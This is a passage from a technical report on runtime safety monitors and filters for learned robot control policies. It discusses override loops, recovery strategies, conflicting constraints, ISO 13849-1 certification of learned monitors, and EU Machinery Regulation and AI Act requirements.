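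Policies trained on varied demonstrations still need the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, π0.5 collided in 20 to 35 percent of runs with familiar obstacles and in 50 to 65 percent of runs with unfamiliar ones. But developers may not need to record detours for every task. Under the filter, a policy trained on detours only in the sponge task completed 65 percent of drawer runs, compared with 5 percent for a policy trained without any detours.

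### Why the same action comes back

Many policies choose their next action from the current observation alone. If the monitor holds the arm still, the next camera image looks almost the same as the last one, so the policy proposes the rejected action again and the arm freezes. If the fallback controller moves the arm back 2 cm instead, the policy moves it forward 2 cm, and the two can alternate until time runs out. The filtered runs in Beaudin and colleagues' real-arm test failed this way.

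A diffusion policy starts from random numbers, so its proposals vary, but this variation may not help much. If one proposal in fifty goes around the obstacle and the policy makes a new proposal every 400 milliseconds, the arm will wait 20 seconds on average.

Policies also repeat themselves after their own mistakes, even when no monitor is involved. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often policies on a small, cheap arm recovered from an error unaided. The best, π0.5, recovered in 31 percent of cases and the worst in 3 percent. ACT, a small imitation policy, got into a repetition loop in 19 colour-sorting runs and completed none. Although an override differs from a failed grasp, the policy has to do something different from what it did before in both cases.

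A component outside the policy can supply the missing memory. *ProbeAct* (2026) records where a grasp failed. If the policy fails again in the same place, the system puts a spherical keep-out zone there, and a barrier filter steers the gripper around it. The system requires a second failure because a permanent zone for every small error would soon restrict the robot too much. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), a planner for several robots, deals with deadlock by adding intermediate goals, such as waypoints along a corridor, which keep the robots moving when the safety constraints give them no direction.

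### Plans left over from before the override

Suppose the policy has output ten actions, the arm has carried out four, and the fallback controller then moves the gripper 10 cm away from someone's hand. The effect of the six actions still in the queue depends on how the policy expresses its actions.

If the actions are target positions, the next one sends the arm back to where it was before the override. To cover a 10 cm gap in one 50-millisecond step, the servo would have to move the gripper towards the hand at 2 m/s. If the actions are displacements, such as "2 cm forward", the arm makes the planned movements from the wrong starting point, and the gripper closes 10 cm from the handle it was meant to grasp.

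The obvious fix is to empty the queue after an override and rerun the policy from the new position. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this and also clears the running average that its policy keeps of earlier plans. But emptying the queue too often causes other problems. In the simulated rabbit operation, replanning after every action made trocar violations far more common.

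Filtering the queued actions one at a time is also risky, because small corrections add up. *VLPSA* (2026) therefore treats the chunk as a path, which a faster filter follows as closely as safety allows. *LIBERO-Safety* includes a filter that corrects the whole chunk at once for the same reason. In simulations by Römer and colleagues, PACS completed 69 to 72 percent of tasks when it planned its motion from the whole chunk, and 41 to 44 percent when it handled each action separately.

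### Two constraints and an open cup

An override has to respect every constraint at once, and this can be impossible even when each constraint is easy to keep by itself.

Suppose a robot is carrying an open cup towards a person at 1 m/s and is 0.3 m away. To stop in time, it must brake at

v² / (2d) = 1² / (2 × 0.3) = 1.67 m/s²

A robot carrying a cup might need to brake at between 1 and 2 m/s² to avoid a collision, when the cup spills if the robot speeds up or brakes at more than 1 m/s². If the brakes can manage 2 m/s², a monitor that checks only for collisions will classify this state as recoverable. A monitor that checks only for spills will also classify it as recoverable, because the robot could continue at a constant speed without spilling. However, the robot cannot avoid both the collision and the spill.

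Each monitor's response is correct for its own constraint, but the robot cannot brake hard and keep going at the same time. To satisfy both constraints, it can brake at no more than 1 m/s², so stopping takes 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5 m, but only 0.3 m remains. Turning aside does not help, because sideways acceleration also spills the water. At this speed, the tightest turn that keeps the water in the cup has a radius of 1 m, which would move the robot less than 5 cm sideways over the 0.3 m available.

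The general point follows from the definition of a recoverable set. Let R_A contain the states from which some sequence of actions keeps constraint A forever, let R_B do the same for B, and let R_AB contain the states from which a single sequence keeps both. Every state in R_AB is in R_A and in R_B. The reverse does not hold, because the sequence that keeps A may differ from the one that keeps B:

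R_AB ⊆ R_A ∩ R_B

The state with the cup at 0.3 m is in R_A and R_B but not in R_AB. Two Simplex modules, each with a valid proof, could therefore let the robot drive into a state from which it must violate one of the constraints. A barrier filter with both constraints would reach a point where its quadratic program has no solution.

Checking the constraints in pairs is not enough either. An arm surrounded by three approaching people may be able to retreat from any two of them but not from all three.

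The remedy for the cup is to calculate the braking distance using only the braking that the spill constraint permits. The barrier function becomes h = d − v²/2 instead of h = d − v²/4, so the filter starts slowing the robot early enough. A change in operating context alone can also make a state unrecoverable. With an empty cup, the robot can begin braking at 0.25 m. If someone fills the cup when the robot is 0.3 m away, the robot can no longer stop in time without spilling, because it now needs 0.5 m.

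In such a state, the robot has to break one of the constraints. If it brakes at 1.67 m/s², it stops in time, but the liquid keeps moving towards the person, which is acceptable for cold water but not for boiling water. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it reaches the person at √(1 − 2 × 1 × 0.3) = 0.63 m/s. That is about the contact model's limit for a blunt impact on the chest, but the bump would probably spill the cup anyway. The designers have to rank these outcomes for each kind of load before the robot picks it up.

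### Where should the robot end up?

The proofs for Simplex and for predictive filters require a state in which the robot can remain indefinitely. For an arm bolted to a bench, this is usually standstill with the brakes on, but an arm that has trapped a hand needs to back off first. An instrument inside a patient may need to release the tissue and withdraw along its entry path, and someone has to decide whether withdrawal would tear anything. The rabbit study gives no guidance on this, because its one automatic abort came before the policy had moved either instrument.

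A walking robot cannot just switch off, because it needs power to balance. Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit for warehouses and factories, learned this from an earlier model. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, engineers had added a safety controller outside the robot, and when communication with it failed, the robot fell over, "creating new risks not previously accounted for". They moved a safety computer on board and added a controlled stop, known as a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Even with these changes, Digit continued to work behind barriers.

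The company's newest model, Digit 5, unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. According to the company's release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Sitting is a sensible safe state for a machine that can lose its balance, because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall.

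Getting into that state takes time, though. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot needs two seconds to sit down and could hit someone up to 1.7 m away if it fell while doing so. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in two seconds, so the robot has to start sitting while that person is still at least 4.9 m away. If someone comes around a corner 2 m away, the robot has too little time to sit, and stopping upright may be safer.

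Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 can carry about 50 pounds (23 kg). A robot that sits down while holding a box has to control the box and stay balanced, and designers need to analyse this pair of constraints together too. The same article notes that legged humanoids pose a bigger risk near people than similar wheeled machines. The evidence for Digit 5 is so far limited to the company's account and demonstrations, and ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots, is unfinished.

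### Getting back to work

Once the robot is safe, one way to resume the task is to plan a new motion from the arm's current position. *ForkCast* (2026) predicts the results of carrying out the policy's next chunk, moving the camera for a better view, or replanning the arm's path, and picks the option with the most predicted progress. On five simulated tasks in which objects slipped or went out of view, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.3 to 30.0 percent. In *VLCP* (2026), a model that rewrites the robot's control code during the task recovered 15 of 55 failed grasps, typically on the third new plan after the miss. Replanning helps, but in both studies most runs that went wrong did not recover.

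The robot can also go back to a point where the policy worked well. In Zheng and colleagues' system, a vision-language model picks good restart points from the demonstrations before the robot starts, such as the moment just after a grasp. When the robot's successive plans disagree too much, the arm goes back to the most recent restart point and the policy starts afresh. Their arm returned in a straight line because nothing was in the way. For cluttered spaces, they suggest replaying the recent motion backwards, since that route was clear moments earlier. A person may have reached into the space since then, so the monitor has to check the return as carefully as any other motion. Some steps, such as cutting, also can't be undone.

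*RESCUE* shows that having the robot back off can help or hurt, depending on the policy. The researchers saved the state of simulated runs at regular intervals and replayed them from those points with different responses. One response was a fixed script in which the robot froze, put down anything in its gripper, drew back and let the policy resume. Of 66 failed runs by one VLA policy, 14 had a point from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on without intervention. With the script, 33 did. The script left the total unchanged for π0.5. For two versions of the first policy with noise added to their actions, the script reduced the total, from 50 to 43 of 51 failed runs for one and from 51 to 41 of 87 for the other.

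Stopping the run and starting again is costly if the monitor raises false alarms. *RESCUE* prices a reset at ten times the duration of a typical successful run. For the first policy, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

- Failures made up 13.7 percent of runs. Stopping one at its very first step saves 220 steps, worth 0.23 resets.
- A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, which covers the reset and a new attempt, less the time that the interrupted run still needed.
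- If f is the share of good runs that the monitor interrupts, the two balance when 0.137 × 0.23 = 0.863 × f × 1.24, so f is about 2.9 percent.

By this calculation, even a perfect detector of failures would do more harm than good if it also interrupted one good run in thirty. A simple monitor that watched for lack of progress interrupted 7 percent of good runs. But every failure in the data was a robot running out of time, so the calculation leaves out injury. If each failure it stopped would also have done damage equivalent to two resets, a monitor could interrupt more than a fifth of good runs before doing more harm than good. The tolerable share would be higher still for a robot with a knife near someone's hand.

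A person can sort out situations that neither replanning nor retreat can resolve, but only after a delay, because someone has to notice the request, understand the scene and take the controls. If this takes ten seconds, the robot must be able to hold its safe state for at least that long. An arm holding a cup can do this, but an instrument clamped on an artery may not be able to. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld pendant that lets a manager stop a Digit 5 instantly, though stopping the robot does not finish its task. Human help also requires enough staff. If each of 500 robots asked for help once an hour and each request took two minutes, the requests would keep about 17 people busy full time.

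The last remedy is to tell the policy that the monitor overruled it. The simplest version adds an input that shows whether the last action was carried out and, if not, what the robot did instead. With that input, the policy can choose different actions for identical camera images. A VLA policy could receive the message in words, such as "the direct route is blocked". Both versions need training data that contain overrides and good responses to them, and ordinary demonstrations contain neither.

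The evidence for this remedy is indirect and comes from reinforcement learning. Phan and colleagues' pendulum policies learned to avoid bad actions only when training penalised them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated groups of robots. A policy trained with a filter collided in 98.3 percent of episodes without it. The filter had turned many different proposed actions into the same safe one, so the learning algorithm could not tell good proposals from bad ones. When the researchers also trained the policy to imitate the filter's corrections, it no longer collided in its training setting of 3 robots, but it still collided in 2 to 13 percent of episodes with 16 robots.

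An extra input can also lead a policy to learn the wrong behavior, as the jaw's position did in the rabbit study. If the arm in the training data always waits after an override, a policy that receives a signal that it was overridden may learn to keep waiting.

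## Can a monitor that uses machine learning count as a certified safety function?

A monitor protects people only if it overrides the policy whenever they are at risk. In machinery standards, a control function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury is a safety function, and its maker must show that it is reliable enough. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for such functions, has five performance levels, from a to e. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, for example by leaving a robot arm moving after a stop signal.

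### Failures per hour

The failure rates below come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, which lists the limits in the 2006 edition. The last column gives the hours of testing without a dangerous failure needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than each level allows.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
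| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 1 million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For level d, T must be long enough that a function failing once in a million hours would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through the test:

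e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ = 3.0 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

One robot would have to run nonstop for 342 years, or a hundred robots for nearly three and a half years. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement from about 3 million hours to 4.7 million. If the developers retrain the network, the earlier hours no longer count unless they can show that the new version is at least as safe.

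Makers of ordinary safety circuits avoid such tests by calculating the failure rate from the parts. According to IFA (2017), a German institute for occupational safety, a performance level depends on the circuit's architecture, the reliability of its components and how well it detects its own faults. It also depends on the software and on measures against design errors and failures that disable several parts at once.

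Suppose a relay fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, or 1.1 times per million hours. It falls within level c by failure rate alone. Engineers can add a second relay and a daily test that stops the machine if either has failed. The machine then loses protection only if both relays fail between two tests, which is extremely unlikely if they fail independently. If 2 percent of failures have a cause that disables both relays, such as overheating, both fail together about 2.3 times per 100 million hours, which is within the range for level e. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* (2026) gives more exact methods for one-channel and two-channel circuits.

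### Misses per hazardous event

A learned detector that conformal calibration has set to miss 5 percent of failures has a different kind of guarantee. Its 5 percent is a share of hazardous events, so the number of misses per hour depends on how often hazards occur:

misses per hour = hazardous events per hour × share missed

| How often a hazard occurs | Misses per hour at 5% | Share it may miss to stay at one miss in a million hours |
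|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 0.05 | 1 in a million |
| Once every 40 hours | 0.00125 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Once every 50,000 hours | 0.000001 | 1 in 20 |

If a hand gets in the way of the knife once an hour, the detector's hourly rate of misses is 50,000 times the upper limit for level d.

Even in the last row, the detector would not have reached level d. The hourly rate mainly covers hardware failures, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. A network that mistakes a hand for a towel has not broken, and it will probably repeat the mistake on similar images. ISO 13849-1 treats errors built into a design separately, as systematic failures, and the 2023 edition has a clause on them (ISO, 2023, table of contents). A computer could therefore meet the hardware requirements for level d while the network running on it misses one hand in twenty.

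Regular testing and redundancy, the usual remedies for hardware faults, also work less well for learned monitors. A daily test can find a welded relay, but a network that passes a test on recorded images can still fail on new ones. Adding a second network helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss 5 percent of cases would together miss 0.25 percent if their errors were independent. But if both miss the same 4 percent, such as scenes with a grey glove on a grey bench, the pair still misses at least 4 percent.

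Measuring misses per event lets engineers stage the events. Supporting a miss rate of 1 in 25,000 takes about 75,000 hazardous events without a miss. With a dummy hand appearing every ten seconds, that would take about 208 hours. However, the staged events have to resemble real ones. The surgical detector that Huang, Cai and colleagues built, for example, did worse on natural failures than on staged ones.

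### Letting the learned monitor only add restrictions

One way to use a learned monitor is to leave the certified function simple. A laser scanner and a conventional safety controller set a speed limit, and the learned monitor may lower that limit but never raise it:

v_max = min(v_certified, v_learned)

At the packing bench, the learned monitor could slow the arm when it detects a knife in the gripper. If it misses the knife, the certified speed limit still applies. The certified controller has to choose the lower of the two speed limits itself, so that no fault in the learned monitor can disable the scanner's stop.

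Extra restrictions can cause harm, since a sudden stop can trap a hand or spill a hot drink. Engineers therefore need to check that every restriction the learned monitor can trigger is safe in any state where it might trigger it.

The main drawback is that the certified limit must already be safe in the worst context. At the packing bench, the arm has to keep to the low limit for a trapped hand even when the learned monitor correctly detects that no hand is there. If the monitor could raise the limit, the arm could move about four times as fast, but the monitor would then be performing a safety function, because an error could expose a trapped hand to that speed.

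A switch in the tool holder can sometimes supply the operating context instead of a learned monitor, and engineers can calculate how often the switch fails. But the switch does not detect that someone has put a different knife in the gripper.

### Certifying the architecture around the learned part

Aviation has gone further in accepting unverified software when other parts of the system keep it safe. ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of such systems in aircraft. NASA has also published guidance, and its researchers have verified the Simplex argument in PVS, a theorem prover that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Slagel, White and colleagues describe the proof in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*.

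Their model includes continuous motion and a monitor that may leave a gap of up to τ seconds between checks. Let S be the safety property, M the test that allows the untrusted controller to continue, and G a condition from which the fallback controller can take over. The whole system always satisfies S if engineers can prove three things:

1. The system starts in a state where S holds, and M or G holds as well.
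2. From any safe state, the system stays safe while the untrusted controller runs between checks, and if M no longer holds, G does.
3. From any state where G holds, the fallback controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

NASA researchers have already proved this general rule, so engineers with a new system only have to prove that it meets the three conditions. They can treat the untrusted controller as a black box, apart from stated limits such as its maximum speed.

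In one example, two drones fly towards each other, and the fallback controller moves one of them sideways. They must always be more than D apart, either along the route or across it. Each flies at up to V_max, and the sideways acceleration is A. The untrusted controller may continue as long as the gap is greater than

D + 2V_max (τ + √(2D/A))

The square root is the time needed to move sideways by D, and 2V_max is the drones' maximum closing speed. With D at 10 m, A at 5 m/s², V_max at 10 m/s and a check every half second, the gap must exceed 10 + 20 × (0.5 + 2) = 60 m. Every extra tenth of a second between checks adds 2 m to the required gap. The proof also requires τ to be shorter than the sideways manoeuvre, which takes 2 seconds here. In another example, the researchers did not discover that τ needed a limit until they were working on the proof.

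This approach is strong when the untrusted part is the policy and the monitor measures something simple, such as the distance between drones. It doesn't solve the problem when the monitor itself is learned, because the proof covers any command from the policy but assumes that M gives the right answer. If a neural network evaluates M from camera images and misses a hand, condition 2 no longer holds. Slagel and colleagues also leave aside the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system.

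### Certifying the learned component itself

The remaining route is to assess the network as part of the safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers the properties, risk factors, methods and processes relevant to this. It distinguishes three uses:

- AI inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that protects people from equipment controlled by AI
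- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

A monitor that recognises knives and sets the speed limit belongs to the first group, while a laser scanner that guards against a VLA policy belongs to the second. TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a monitor against it.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to fill this gap. Part 1 is titled "Requirements", and the project began in May 2024. According to BSI, the scope is unchanged from the original document, except that it now mentions verification as well as design, and the series includes details specific to machine learning. Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Even with a finished specification, a maker would still need evidence about its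 particular network, but the maker and the assessor would have an agreed list of what that evidence should include.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. It allows a safety component to consist of software and doesn't ban machine learning from safety functions. It sorts certain products into two lists, which determine who has to assess them.

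| List | Relevant products | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and similar systems built into a machine | A notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised to assess products |
| Annex I, Part B | Devices that detect people, and logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |

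Minutes from the European Commission (2026) confirm this division. A conventional laser scanner therefore belongs in Part B, while a person detector that keeps learning during operation belongs in Part A. If the learning system is built into a robot, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* of the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery (2026).

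The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the term covers a network that was frozen after training. In ordinary language, a frozen network no longer evolves, but Intertek (2025) says frozen models count because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek's view has no official status, and the company benefits from a broad reading because it sells testing services.

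The Commission's guide to the regulation should eventually help, although it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editorial group for the Commission's guide had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions as of 11 November 2026. For a network that detects people, whether Part A or Part B applies may make little difference for now. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards for AI are available under the regulation, so the manufacturer would probably need a notified body even under Part B.

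The regulation's technical requirements also oblige the manufacturer to establish the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. They forbid operators and the machine from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. On a plain reading, a monitor that selects from a table of limits the manufacturer has already assessed could comply if it selects reliably. A language model that writes a new limit for each instruction would be much harder to justify.

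Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", which is hard to reconcile with a policy that accepts any spoken task. They must record data on safety decisions and keep that data available for a year.

Some robots in this report may fall outside the regulation. It excludes research machines designed for temporary use in laboratories, and many household appliances, which might include the kitchen arm.

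### How the AI Act now applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have imposed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but most of its requirements for those systems no longer apply directly.

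The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those recognised under the AI Act. From January 2027 until the additions apply, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements and assessment rules apply without them.

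The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used only for convenience or performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

If the maker of a learned monitor presents it as a way to prevent injuries, its intended purpose appears to meet the new definition, even if the monitor can only add restrictions. Engineers may still regard it as an optional extra because the certified scanner already makes the robot safe enough. Keeping the certified function simple makes the safety case easier, but it doesn't necessarily exempt the learned monitor from the law.

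### Can learned perception carry a safety function?

Nesti and colleagues, who built the Simplex systems for the pendulum and the rover, treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition. Networks can fail on unfamiliar objects, and a printed patch can fool them. The hardware and software that run them are designed for good average speed, so their slowest response time is hard to predict, but a safety function must respond in time on every cycle. The researchers do allow a monitor to use a network to estimate the recoverable set, but they advise certifying the network's behaviour first.

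Industry has also been cautious. At a meeting in April 2025, a representative of the European standards bodies said that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems (European Commission, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2025).

One argument for learned perception is that simple sensors cannot measure some things that matter for safety. A laser scanner can reach a high performance level and still give the same reading for a knife and a sponge, or for a packer and a child. Its certificate covers how reliably it measures distance, but the danger may depend on something else. EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects machine safety include a vision system that detects people. The Machinery Regulation's assessment procedure would also make little sense if no learned component could ever pass it.

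Both sides are right about the sensors, and much of their disagreement depends on what the robot would do without the learned monitor. Suppose a robot already carries boiling water past people, with only a scanner to protect them. Adding a monitor that recognises 95 percent of dangerous situations could prevent most scalds, even though it has no performance level. But if the company lets the robot carry boiling water near people only because it has the monitor, every miss is a risk that did not exist before. That second use needs the kind of evidence ISO 13849-1 requires for a safety function, and a 5 percent miss rate falls far short of it.
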